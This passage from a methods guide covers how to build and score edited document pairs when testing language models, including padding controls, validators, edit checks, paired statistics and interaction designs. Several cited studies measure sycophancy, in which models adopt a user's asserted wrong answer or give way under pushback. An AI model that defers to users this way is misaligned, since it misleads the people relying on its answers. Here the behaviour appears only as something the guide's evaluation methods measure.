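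Diluted attention can't explain the losses with masked padding, because masked tokens receive no attention and so take none from the evidence. It also fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' own filtering results. In the series that removed only random passages, about 26,000 tokens of near-misses remained throughout. If random passages attract as little attention as repeated text does, the formula predicts almost no gain from removing them and a large gain from removing near-misses, but accuracy rose about equally in both cases. Gao and colleagues measured the attention gap for repeated text but not for random passages, which may draw more attention, so the mismatch weakens the explanation without refuting it. They also tried to concentrate the model's attention on the highest-scoring tokens directly, which made its answers worse. They attribute this to changing a setting that the model had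 been trained with, so the result is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

Shorter reasoning is a plausible explanation for the olympiad results. Rodionov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning traces written with padding. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the padding left in and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% it had reached without any padding. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, rising from 67.8% to 69.3% even with the padding removed, compared with 74.5% without padding. More checking therefore helps, but padding also makes the checking less effective. Further training on padded examples restored the length of a smaller model's reasoning but not all of its accuracy.

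Shorter reasoning can't explain every loss either. Du and colleagues' MMLU prompt told the models to give only the number of the right option, so there was no written reasoning to shorten, yet Llama-3.1-8B still lost about 20 points. The main cause evidently differs between tasks. A builder who finds a loss can narrow down its cause in a particular set by asking the model to recite the relevant text, moving the evidence next to the question and recording how long the model reasons in each version.

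### Padding as a control

Padding is also useful when another change makes the prompt longer and the extra length might explain the result. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave models a list of Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing mistake. With the harder set of distractor sentences, accuracy fell when the list grew from 4 to 100 sentences, from 98.8% to 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 92.6% to 21.2% for HyperCLOVAX-Think, a Korean model. The longer list is harder to search, but it also makes the prompt much longer, and either could have lowered accuracy.

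Lee and Son separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of options by adding padding without changing the options. They used Korean prose, English translations, symbols and numbered lists, each placed either before or after the question. The padded prompts had about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, at least as many as the unpadded prompts with long lists. If length had caused the drop, padding a list of four sentences should have caused a similar drop. They conclude that the main difficulty was choosing among so many similar sentences, and that length was secondary.

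For each model, they report the range between the most and least harmful padding at 100 options, which was under 14 points for the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, another Korean model. This range only measures how much the effect varies between paddings, so it would be zero if all eight lowered a model's score by 20 points. They also plot the unpadded prompts against the average over the eight paddings, which shows the effect of length more directly.

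HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception, with a range of 47 points on the easier set and an especially large drop after English text. A single choice of padding could have made this model look either robust or fragile, so a length control needs more than one kind of padding. The result also can't be carried over to other models without testing. Adding 3,750 spaces, which is within the same range of lengths, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 11.5 points.

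## Checking that only one condition changed

Any of these edits can change more than its builder intended. After a deletion, the model may still be able to recover the answer from another sentence, and padding lengthens the input but also moves the evidence. The builder therefore needs *validators* (people, programs or models that check whether an edited input still has its intended label) and checks unrelated to the label.

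The table lists five checks in a sensible order, since an item with the wrong label isn't worth checking for style. The examples come from changing the bridge's opening year to 1948 in the longer Harlow document, where the town celebrates the fiftieth anniversary of the opening in 1981.

| Check | Example of a fault | How the fault shows in the results |
|---|---|---|
| The intended label holds | The new sentence reads "It was due to open in 1948" | Careful readers fail too, and different models agree on the same "wrong" answer |
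| The document supports no second answer | Another new sentence reads "It opened to cars in 1950" | Answers split between two years, and one model may give both on different runs |
| No trace of the old answer remains | The anniversary is still in 1981, which implies 1931 | The model still answers 1931, even though it can't remember an invented bridge |
| Length and format match | The edited version is a bulleted list and the original is prose | A control edit that changes only the format moves the answers just as much |
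| The style does not give the edit away | Every edited sentence begins with "Notably" | Results change when someone else writes the same edits |

Most of these faults look like the weakness under test. A builder who expects models to keep giving old answers will take an answer of 1931 as confirmation, although the anniversary sentence still supports that year. The edit should have moved the celebration to 1998.

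If a fault may affect some of the items, the builder can recalculate the result without them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) put a model's earlier wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages containing the right one. It excluded 177 of 2,020 combinations of model and question for lack of suitable passages. In 90 of the remaining 1,843, the passages also contained the wrong answer, which might have given it some support. Leaving those 90 out lowered the share of responses that repeated a confidently stated wrong answer only from 9.1% to 8.8%, so the overlap explains very little of the repetition.

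The format check applies to the model's answers as well as to the inputs. In a side experiment with a small model, Pagadala and colleagues scored 154 of 400 responses as correct without a wrong hint and none of 400 with one. When they read the responses, they found that every one scored as wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the scoring program had failed to remove it. With the marker deleted, all 800 responses were correct. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker, and this alone produced an apparent 38.5-point drop in accuracy.

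### Building a pair in six steps

Xu and colleagues built most of these checks into their procedure for editing scientific papers. Applied to the Harlow document, it would work as follows:

1. *Evidence closure.* Start from the sentences that the dataset marks as evidence and add those that refer to them or depend on them. "It opened in 1931" brings in the anniversary sentence and the ferry that closed "later that year".
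2. *Typed answer slots.* Record the answer as a value of a known type, here a year, and link it to the smallest statement that determines it.
3. *Type-preserving proposal.* Choose a plausible new value of the same type that isn't just another way of writing the old one. The year 1948 qualifies.
4. *Dependent rewrite.* Carry the change through the evidence closure and leave everything else alone. The celebration moves to 1998, and the deck is still steel.
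5. *Automatic validation.* Check that the answer has changed and has the right type, that the edit stayed within the closure, that nothing still supports the old answer and that no new contradiction has appeared. A verifier that sees only the document must also arrive at the intended new answer.
6. *Human review.* Before running any model on the pairs reserved for evaluation, have people read each one in full, without telling them which training methods are under comparison.

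Once evaluation has begun, Xu and colleagues reject ambiguous pairs instead of repairing them. Repairs at that stage would let a researcher fix only the pairs that hurt a favoured method. Rejection can also be selective, so the reviewers must not see the models' answers.

The first step is the weakest because it depends on the dataset's evidence marks. Atanasova and colleagues found many facts repeated outside the sentences they had deleted, so the search for remaining support in step five has to cover the whole document, not just the closure.

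For step three, Xu and colleagues define six edit operators, each with its own checks.

| Operator | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Method A → Method B | Both are the same kind of thing, and no later phrase still refers to A |
| Number | 4.2 → 2.4 points | Unit and precision are the same, and tables agree with the text |
| Direction | improves → degrades | The opposite verb fits the sentence |
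| Polarity | supported → not supported | Everything that depends on the negation has changed too |
| Comparison | A > B → B > A | The measure and the things compared are the same |
| Bounded set | {A, B} → {A, C} | The set has the same size and the same types of member |

Each check guards against a particular kind of text left over from the original paper. If a table's figure has changed from 4.2 to 2.4 points but the discussion still mentions "a gain of more than four points", a search for "4.2" won't find that phrase. The direction operator can also leave a conclusion that recommends a method which now lowers accuracy, and a model could reasonably treat the new result as a misprint.

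From each original, the procedure makes four modified versions.

| Version | Edit to the Harlow document | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "It opened in 1931" becomes "Its opening was in 1931" | 1931 |
| Irrelevant insertion | Paragraphs from a document about another structure, of matched length and similar topic | 1931 |
| Evidence deletion | The whole evidence closure disappears, and any broken connecting words are repaired | The document does not give the year |
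| Answer change | 1931 becomes 1948, and the anniversary moves to 1998 | 1948 |

The paraphrase is the control for the answer change. Both versions reword the same sentence, so if a model is right after the paraphrase but wrong after the answer change, the new fact caused the failure. None of the four versions controls for the deletion, so it still needs to be compared with a version that deletes the same length of irrelevant text.

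### Comparing the validators

Exact rules take little compute and treat every item alike, but they find only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on such rules. It studies *reward models*, which score responses so that developers can train other models to write higher-scoring ones. A reward model may favour a response for its headings or confident tone, so a program removes such features from the better of two responses and measures how much the score changes.

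An edited response must pass these tests:

- It is not empty and differs from the original.
- It shares enough tokens with the original: at least 55% for chat and safety, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.
- It keeps every number, if the response is mathematics or code.

The stricter thresholds reflect how easily a small edit can make a proof or a program wrong. But token overlap doesn't measure word order. Changing "The bridge opened in 1931 and closed in 1948" to "The bridge opened in 1948 and closed in 1931" keeps every token and number but changes the answer to when the bridge opened. A faithful paraphrase could fail the overlap test because it uses different words. Liu and colleagues accept that their edits may sometimes alter useful information or leave part of the targeted feature in place.

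If no edit of a response passes, DynaCF sets the response's measured sensitivity to zero. This default is cautious during training because it leaves the item's weight unchanged. In a test set, it would count every unchecked item as evidence of robustness, so a builder should exclude such items and report how many there were.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) compared a rule, a model judge and people as validators of the same kind of edit. They trained a small language model to rewrite mathematics problems in an emotional tone without changing the mathematics. Raising one training setting made the model favour emotion over accuracy more strongly, which produced progressively worse edits. The table shows the share of rewrites that each validator accepted.

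| Emotion setting | Program that checks numbers and quantities | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 66.5% | 10% | 83% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |

The program checked 600 rewrites at each setting, while the judge and the people rated the same 20. All three validators approved nearly everything at the lowest setting, so a builder who tested them only there would have thought they were interchangeable. At the middle setting, people accepted 83% of the rewrites and the judge accepted 10%. Agreeing with people on good edits therefore doesn't show that a validator can detect bad ones. A builder should include some deliberately broken edits, such as a swapped pair of years, and count how many each validator catches.

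The human ratings are not decisive either. Dokme and colleagues describe one rewrite where the judge detected a change in meaning that the annotators missed, and another where the judge flagged an ambiguity already in the original problem. For the final dataset, they ran the number check first, then the judge, and had people review every flagged rewrite. They found changed mathematical content in 0.8% to 1.4% of the emotional rewrites and in 2.0% to 3.0% of the versions rewritten back into a neutral tone, and replaced those items. These rates may be slightly low because nobody reviewed the rewrites that passed both automatic checks.

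The error rate was nearly one in five for Levy and colleagues' edits. These edits added misleading material close to the answer, so they were much more likely to change the label than edits to tone. A builder should therefore measure the error rate for each type of edit rather than borrow a rate from another dataset.

### UNMASK: rewriting until the pattern has gone

A builder can return a failed edit to the model that wrote it instead of discarding it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this to identify which shortcuts a text classifier uses. One of its tests uses the sentence pairs in MNLI, where words such as "not" and "never" are more common in the second sentence when the answer is "contradiction". A classifier might therefore treat those words as a sign of contradiction.

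A language model first proposes such patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. For every pattern that is statistically linked to a label, the loop then works as follows:

1. Take an example that contains the pattern, such as "The hotel was not open".
2. Ask GPT-4o for a minimal edit that removes the pattern and preserves the relationship between the two sentences, such as "The hotel was closed".
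3. Run the pattern's program on the result. If it still returns true, reject the edit.
4. Ask a different model, Qwen3-32B, whether the relationship is the same. If not, reject the edit.
5. Send a rejected edit back to GPT-4o with the reason and all its earlier attempts, and repeat until an edit passes or the attempts run out.

The classifier then scores both versions. If its probability for "contradiction" falls clearly and consistently when the negation words are removed, it was using them. The average drop was 7.9 percentage points.

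In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 harder items, chosen from a set on which people often disagree. A 6% error rate may be tolerable when an effect is large, but if a model changes its answer on only 10% of pairs, mislabeled pairs could account for more than half of the changes.

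The loop can also let through more bad edits than the judge's error rate suggests. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad edits and GPT-4o never produces a good edit for some item, the chance that a bad edit passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An audit should therefore check separately the edits that needed many attempts.

The program that defines a pattern needs testing too. The published program for negation splits the sentence at spaces and looks for exact matches, so it finds "never" but not "never" with a comma attached. An edit that only added the comma would pass step three. If the classifier's prediction then stayed the same, the builder would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use negation.

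When a text contains several suspected patterns, GPT-4o normally removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the measured effect is then an upper limit on the effect of each pattern alone. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, each of the ten patterns had a significant effect on BERT when patterns were removed together. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, the effect of interjections was no longer significant.

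### Edits that give themselves away

An edit can pass every check on its content and still be recognisable as an edit. The model that writes the edits may favour certain phrases, or a deletion may leave an awkward join. PrOntoQA's distractors had a similar flaw, because their invented animals appeared nowhere else in the puzzle. If every edited document has such a mark, the model being tested can respond to the mark, and we will learn little from the results about how it uses the evidence.

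The builder can look for marks by training a small classifier to tell edited documents from originals. The classifier is trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, with both versions of a pair kept together. If half the test documents are edited, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A score close to that is reassuring, though a stronger classifier might still find marks. If the score is much higher, such as 85%, the words the classifier relies on usually reveal the problem.

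For inserted sentences, the classifier should compare the insertion under test with the control insertion, because the extra sentence would always distinguish an edited document from its original. The builder first masks the intended difference. If the classifier can still separate "A visitor once guessed that it opened in [year]" from the neutral remarks, the two sets differ in more than the year. These sets do, because one mentions an opening and the other a cost. The builder could add neutral remarks about openings that give no date.

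A detectable mark left by an edit does not necessarily affect the model's answers. Dokme and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four models to distinguish original problems, emotional rewrites, neutralized rewrites and unemotional paraphrases. It identified the emotional rewrites almost perfectly, as expected, because the edit was meant to be noticeable. The paraphrases also formed a distinct group, yet they changed accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, in no consistent direction. Because the classifier tests only whether a model could recognise an edit, a control edit such as the paraphrase is needed to test whether the edit affects the answers.

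The control items should therefore go through the same kind of rewriting as the items under test. Emotional rewriting lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 10 points for most of the eighteen models, and Dokme and colleagues used several controls to find out why. Paraphrases of matched length, archaic rewrites and bureaucratic rewrites did not systematically lower accuracy. Rewrites with disgusting content but no emotional words lowered it by about 3.5 points. Without that last control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from emotional language.

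The paraphrases came from a different model than the emotional rewrites, so they don't rule out an effect of the rewriting model itself. The neutralized versions are a better check because the same small model wrote both them and the emotional versions. When it rewrote the emotional problems in a neutral tone, the models under test correctly solved 70% of the problems that the emotional version had made them get wrong.

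Ravuru and Srivastava's results on film reviews serve as another control. Words such as "excellent" predict a positive review because they express the opinion itself, so replacing one with another word of praise should not change the classifier's prediction. None of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had a significant effect, and the average shift was below one percentage point. Rewriting by GPT-4o alone evidently did not change this classifier's predictions much.

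For an invented fact, such as the year the Harlow bridge opened, a builder can avoid the problem almost entirely by generating both the 1931 and the 1948 version from one template, so that neither is an edited copy of the other. Choosing at random which version to call the original also prevents a model from associating earlier years with originals.

### A worked fault: two changes at once

Pagadala and colleagues' main experiment is an example of a comparison that changes several conditions together. They gave four open-weight models passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the right answer. In one condition, the conversation included a confident earlier reply from the model itself, which in the bridge example would be "The answer is 1948." In another, the user wrote "I'm certain the answer is 1948. Please confirm it." The table shows by how many percentage points each condition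 changed the abstention rate compared with no hint.

| Model | Model's own confident answer | User insists and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | −6.7 | +21.1 |
| Gemma 4 | −31.9 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The gap for gpt-oss-120b is 48 points, far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the speaker and the wording changed together. Models may become more careful when a user presses them than when they see their own earlier answer. Alternatively, the wording may explain the gap. Only the user's message asked for confirmation, so a model that replies "I cannot confirm this from the passages" has answered the request literally, and the scoring rule may count that as abstention. Pagadala and colleagues say that their design can't separate these explanations.

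Changing one thing at a time would separate the effects of the speaker, the request and the stated certainty. Moving "The answer is 1948" from the model's earlier reply to the user's message changes only the speaker. Adding "Please confirm it" to that message then changes only the request, and adding "I'm certain" can test the effect of stated certainty in the same way.

Pagadala and colleagues did match the wording in separate runs where the models could search for evidence. They first compared a user's "My own guess is ..., but I'm not sure" with the model's "My best guess without searching is ..., but I'm not sure". Models adopted the wrong answer 7 points more often when it came from the user. When the user's message used the model's exact sentence, the average difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −6 to 6 points. With that wording, Qwen3.5 adopted the user's answer 7 points more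 often than its own, and Nemotron 7 points less often, with 100 questions for each model. These runs measured how often models adopted tentative guesses, so they don't explain the shifts in abstention, but they show that a difference of a few words can look like an effect of the speaker.

The fault affects only comparisons between the two conditions. When the supplied passages contained the right answer, adding Nemotron's own confident wrong answer lowered its accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2%, with the same passages in the same order. The other three models' accuracy changed by no more than two points, so an extra turn in the conversation probably does little harm by itself. Giving Nemotron a harmless earlier reply of the same length would have tested this directly.

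## Scoring pairs and allowing for chance variation

After checking the pairs, the builder scores the model's answers, and the same answers can give very different figures depending on the measure. In the example below, one edit lowers accuracy by 10 points, changes whether the answer is correct in 20% of pairs, and makes the model fail 17.6% of the questions it first got right.

### Six measures

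The builder scores each version against its own label. The table lists six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each version | Share of right answers, separately for originals and edited versions | How well does the model do on each kind of input? | Equal accuracies can hide many changed answers |
| Paired drop | Accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the edited versions | What does the edit cost overall? | Gains on some questions cancel losses on others |
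| Flip rate | Share of pairs with two different answers | How often does the answer change? | It counts corrections, new mistakes and chance changes alike |
| Loss among originally correct | Of the pairs right on the original, the share wrong after the edit | How often does the edit spoil a right answer? | It ignores gains, and each model has its own set of questions |
| Move to the named answer | Of the pairs where the model first gave another answer, the share where it switches to the one named | Does the model adopt the answer in the inserted sentence? | Some switches would happen without the sentence |
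| Both correct | Share of pairs right on both versions | How often is the model right whichever version it gets? | It is low on hard questions even if the edit does nothing |

The flip rate is the easiest measure to misread. When an edit changes the correct answer, a high flip rate is desirable, and failure is usually measured by the bypass rate, the share of originally correct questions on which the model keeps its old answer. Even when the correct answer stays the same, a flip can be an improvement. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested how eleven models respond when a user disputes their answer, warns that a single rate combines cases where models correct themselves with cases where they give in to the user.

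A low flip rate can be misleading too. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of bias towards particular options in multiple-choice tests, found that the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. A model may therefore flip less than another because the questions are easier for it. A model can also have a low flip rate because it gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a question.

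When one version of a pair has an inserted sentence, it also matters which answer the model switches to. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students mentioning an answer to a tutor. Models that changed their answer generally switched to the student's, but not always.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 400 questions like the one about the Harlow bridge, with and without a sentence that names a wrong year.

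| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 280 | 60 | 340 |
| Wrong on the original | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 340/400, or 85%, to 300/400, or 75%, so the paired drop is 10 points. Another 400 questions would give a slightly different drop, so the result needs a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each question:

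1. Score each pair +1 if the edit lost a right answer, −1 if it gained one and 0 otherwise. The mean is (60 − 20)/400 = 0.10.
2. Find the variance, which is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean: 80/400 − 0.10² = 0.19.
3. Divide by the number of pairs and take the square root to get the standard error: √(0.19/400) = 0.0218.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives 0.043.

The drop is therefore 10 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points (5.7 to 14.3). If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the margin would be 5.5 points. Pairing narrows it because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other.

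The model went from right to wrong in 60 pairs and from wrong to right in 20, so correctness changed in 80 pairs, or 20%. The flip rate is between 20% and 30%, because the model may also have switched from one wrong year to another in some of the 40 pairs it got wrong both times. It lost 60 of its 340 originally correct answers, or 17.6%, and was right on both versions in 280 pairs, or 70%.

Calculating the share of pairs in which the model switches to the named answer requires the answers themselves. If the model gave the named year on 4 of the originals and switched to it in 51 of the other 396 pairs, the share is 51/396, or 12.9%.

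### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

None of these figures measures how the model would have reacted to a harmless change. To measure that, the builder can paraphrase the same 400 originals and score the paraphrases in the same way.

| | Wrong year named | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 280 | 308 |
| Right only on the original | 60 | 32 |
| Right only on the edited version | 20 | 28 |
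| Wrong on both versions | 40 | 32 |
| Drop in accuracy | 10 points | 1 point |
| Correctness changed | 20% | 15% |
| Originally correct answers lost | 17.6% | 9.4% |

The paraphrase changes whether the answer is correct in 15% of pairs, but accuracy falls by only one point because 28 gains nearly cancel 32 losses. If an edit makes no overall difference, each change is like a fair coin toss between a loss and a gain. Sixty changes would then split at least as unevenly as 32 to 28 about 70% of the time, while 80 changes would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 20 less than once in 10,000 tries.

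Naming the wrong year changes correctness in 20% of pairs, but a harmless paraphrase does so in 15%, so the 20% figure alone greatly overstates the effect of the wrong year. The 5-point difference between the two rates understates the harm. Compared with the paraphrase, the wrong year causes 28 more losses and 8 fewer gains, so the model gets 36 fewer answers right, a drop of 9 points in accuracy. The difference in change rates is smaller because the 8 fewer gains offset 8 of the extra losses, leaving 20 extra changes, or 5 points.

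The 9-point difference requires a separate interval, calculated by comparing each paraphrased question directly with its edited version. If the model answers only the paraphrase correctly in 60 pairs and only the edited version correctly in 24, the same four steps give a margin of 4.4 points.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this comparison can matter. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out any where the patient's gender was medically relevant. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered word. In the other, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap. The table shows how often two models changed their answers.

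| Model | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | Chance of so large an excess if there were no real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-billion-parameter version | 14.9% | 14.1% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 7.4% | 6.0% | 4% |

The gender swap changed only about seven more of the smaller model's answers than the paraphrase did, so the 14.9% figure is weaker evidence of gender bias than it looks on its own. The larger model's answers changed slightly more often with the gender swap than with the paraphrase, so the common summary that gender swaps flip answers as often as paraphrases is accurate only for the smaller model.

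The paraphrase must change about as much text as the edit. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmful. An exact match isn't always possible, because some of their edits made the text several times longer and GPT-5.2 couldn't paraphrase that heavily.

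A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, particularly in a medical history. This makes more answers change in the control and can hide a real effect, so a result like the smaller model's doesn't prove that gender has no influence. Yang and colleagues checked that their method can detect a large effect by asking whether the patient was male. The gender swap changed 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to that question, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did.

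Counting flips also misses changes that are too small to alter the final answer. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The answer rarely changed because the log-odds were usually much more than 0.5 away from the point where the answer would switch. Where a model's probabilities are available, a builder should compare them as well as the answers.

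### Running each version several times

A model may answer the same question with 1931 on one run and 1932 on the next, because it normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this *prediction noise* and separates it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the model more times on the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

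Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used repeated runs to measure how much an answer depends on each part of a prompt:

1. Run the model ten times on the original prompt.
2. Keep the prompt only if one answer, A, appears in at least 70% of those runs.
3. Remove one segment s, such as a piece of evidence, and run the shortened prompt ten times.
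4. Calculate how far the removal lowers the rate of answer A.

If c_orig is the share of original runs that give A and c_−s is the share after the removal, the score is

(c_orig − c_−s) / c_orig

with any negative result set to zero. Suppose the model answers 1931 in nine of ten runs, and in three of ten after we remove "It opened in 1931." The score is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67, so the removal eliminated two-thirds of the original answers. The 70% rule keeps out prompts where the model wavers so much that any removal would seem to matter.

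Setting negative results to zero biases the average of many scores upward. Suppose the model gives A 80% of the time both with and without the segment, so the true score is zero. In ten runs of each, the two rates will usually differ by chance, and because negative differences are counted as zero, the average score is about 0.09. A builder averaging many pairs should therefore keep the negative values.

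The procedure also requires many runs: 210 for a document with 20 removable sentences. The paper's main purpose is to avoid this by training a second model to forecast the scores from a single run. That model's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured scores, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 when it simply read the same run.

For a whole set of pairs, the builder scores each question by the share of runs answered correctly on the original minus the share on the edited version, then calculates the interval from these differences as before. Ten runs of one question still count as one observation. Miller calculates that if questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question reduce the variance of the scores by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a handful of runs,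 new questions are usually a better use of the money.

Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang estimates that the gap between two models on HumanEval's 164 programming questions must reach about 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

Setting the model's *temperature*, the amount of randomness in its choices, to zero also makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against it. A model that answers 1931 in 55% of runs will then give that answer every time. If the edit lowers the 55% to 45%, the model will always give the other answer, so a shift of 10 points will look like one of 100.

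Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the text stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses them as a null test, in which two independent samples from one model should show no difference. But a model may also react to any rewording, so the paraphrase is still needed. Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons with four kinds of edit to medical cases, and in 14 the answers varied more than under repeated sampling. In only 2 of those 14 did they also vary more than under paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of this gap.

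### Pairs from the same document

The margin of 4.3 points assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If they come from 100 documents with four questions each, one difficult document may cause errors in all four of its pairs. In the extreme case, where all four pairs always give the same result, the test has only 100 independent observations. The standard error then doubles, which raises the margin on the 10-point drop to 8.5 points.

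The real adjustment usually lies between these extremes. For n pairs with differences d and mean difference d̄, Miller's formula is

SE = (1/n) √[Σ (sum of d − d̄ within one document)²]

where Σ adds up the squared sums for all documents. If deviations within a document tend to point the same way, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment made the standard error of a model's score three times as large.

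The *bootstrap* is an alternative. The builder draws documents at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the result. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Everything made from one document must stay together, including its paraphrase and all its edited versions. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland resampled whole prompts because their 16,320 test scores came from only 281 prompts. Kaplan likewise treats six wordings of one question as a single unit. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles both pairing and clustering.

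### Testing many edits at once

At a threshold of 5%, about one test in 20 will appear significant when there is no effect. A study with three edits, five models and four measures involves 60 tests, so if there were no effects, there would be about three false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008.

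Yang and colleagues applied this when they repeated part of MedPerturb, an earlier study which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of their 120 tests against matched paraphrases were significant. All five involved Llama-3.1-8B and the same edit, which added exclamations and words like "really". None of the gender tests was significant.

The correction covered each group of 12 tests separately, not all 120 together. With ten groups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 40% if the groups were independent. The increase in flips for the exclamation edit had a p-value of 0.001, which passes the threshold for 12 tests but not the one for 120. This makes the few positive findings slightly less secure but doesn't affect the negative ones.

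Ranking language models also creates many tests, since comparing every two of six models takes 15 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a single statistical model for all the comparisons, with questions or groups of related questions as a source of random variation. Builders can use the same approach to rank several models by their paired drops.

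### Counting only questions the model first got right

Counting losses only among originally correct answers creates a bias, because some of those answers were lucky. Suppose one model always answers 320 of 400 questions correctly and always gets the other 80 wrong. Another always answers 240 correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 160. Both are 80% accurate. If we run the same unedited questions again, the first model loses none of its 320 correct answers, while the second loses about 40, or 12.5%.

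To remove this bias, the builder can choose the questions with one set of runs and measure the drop with fresh runs of both versions. On a fresh run of the 320 original questions it first got right, the second model would score about 87.5%, so the edit's effect should be measured from that score.

Each model also has its own set of questions, so a weak model left with only easy ones can appear more robust than a strong model whose set includes hard ones. The same problem arises when comparing two rates for one model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a model gives in to pushback on questions it first got right, and how often new evidence corrects it on questions it first got wrong. Both definitions make sense, but a gap between the two rates may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. To compare models, the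 builder can use the questions that all of them got right and also report each model's drop over the full set.

Keeping only firm answers, such as those given in at least 70% of runs, discards many questions where a model was close to undecided. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that pushback had several times more effect on such questions. Yet questions that the models answered with certainty made up about half of the total effect in the most affected models, so neither group can substitute for the other. It is best to report results separately by how consistently the model answered the original.

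### Combining the three edits

Testing each edit alone can't show whether one worsens the effect of another. A two-by-two-by-two design covers every combination of three edits, each present or absent: naming a wrong answer, removing the evidence and adding padding. This makes eight versions of each question. When an edit is absent, its control is used instead. For example, a neutral sentence replaces the one naming the wrong answer, or an irrelevant sentence is deleted instead of the evidence.

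Accuracy is hard to compare across the eight versions because the right response is 1931 in four of them and to abstain in the other four. The share of answers that give the named year, 1948, means the same thing in all eight. The results in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Padding | Neutral sentence | 1948 named | Effect of naming 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
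| Present | Added | 1% | 25% | 24 points |
| Removed | None | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| Removed | Added | 2% | 40% | 38 points |

Two edits *interact* if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. With the evidence, naming 1948 has an effect of 9 points in a short document and 24 in a padded one, so the interaction is 15 points. Without the evidence, padding doesn't change the effect, so the interaction is zero. The difference between these two interactions is a three-way interaction. Here, padding increases the effect only when the evidence is present, which suggests that it makes the model rely more on the visitor's guess by making the evidence harder to use.

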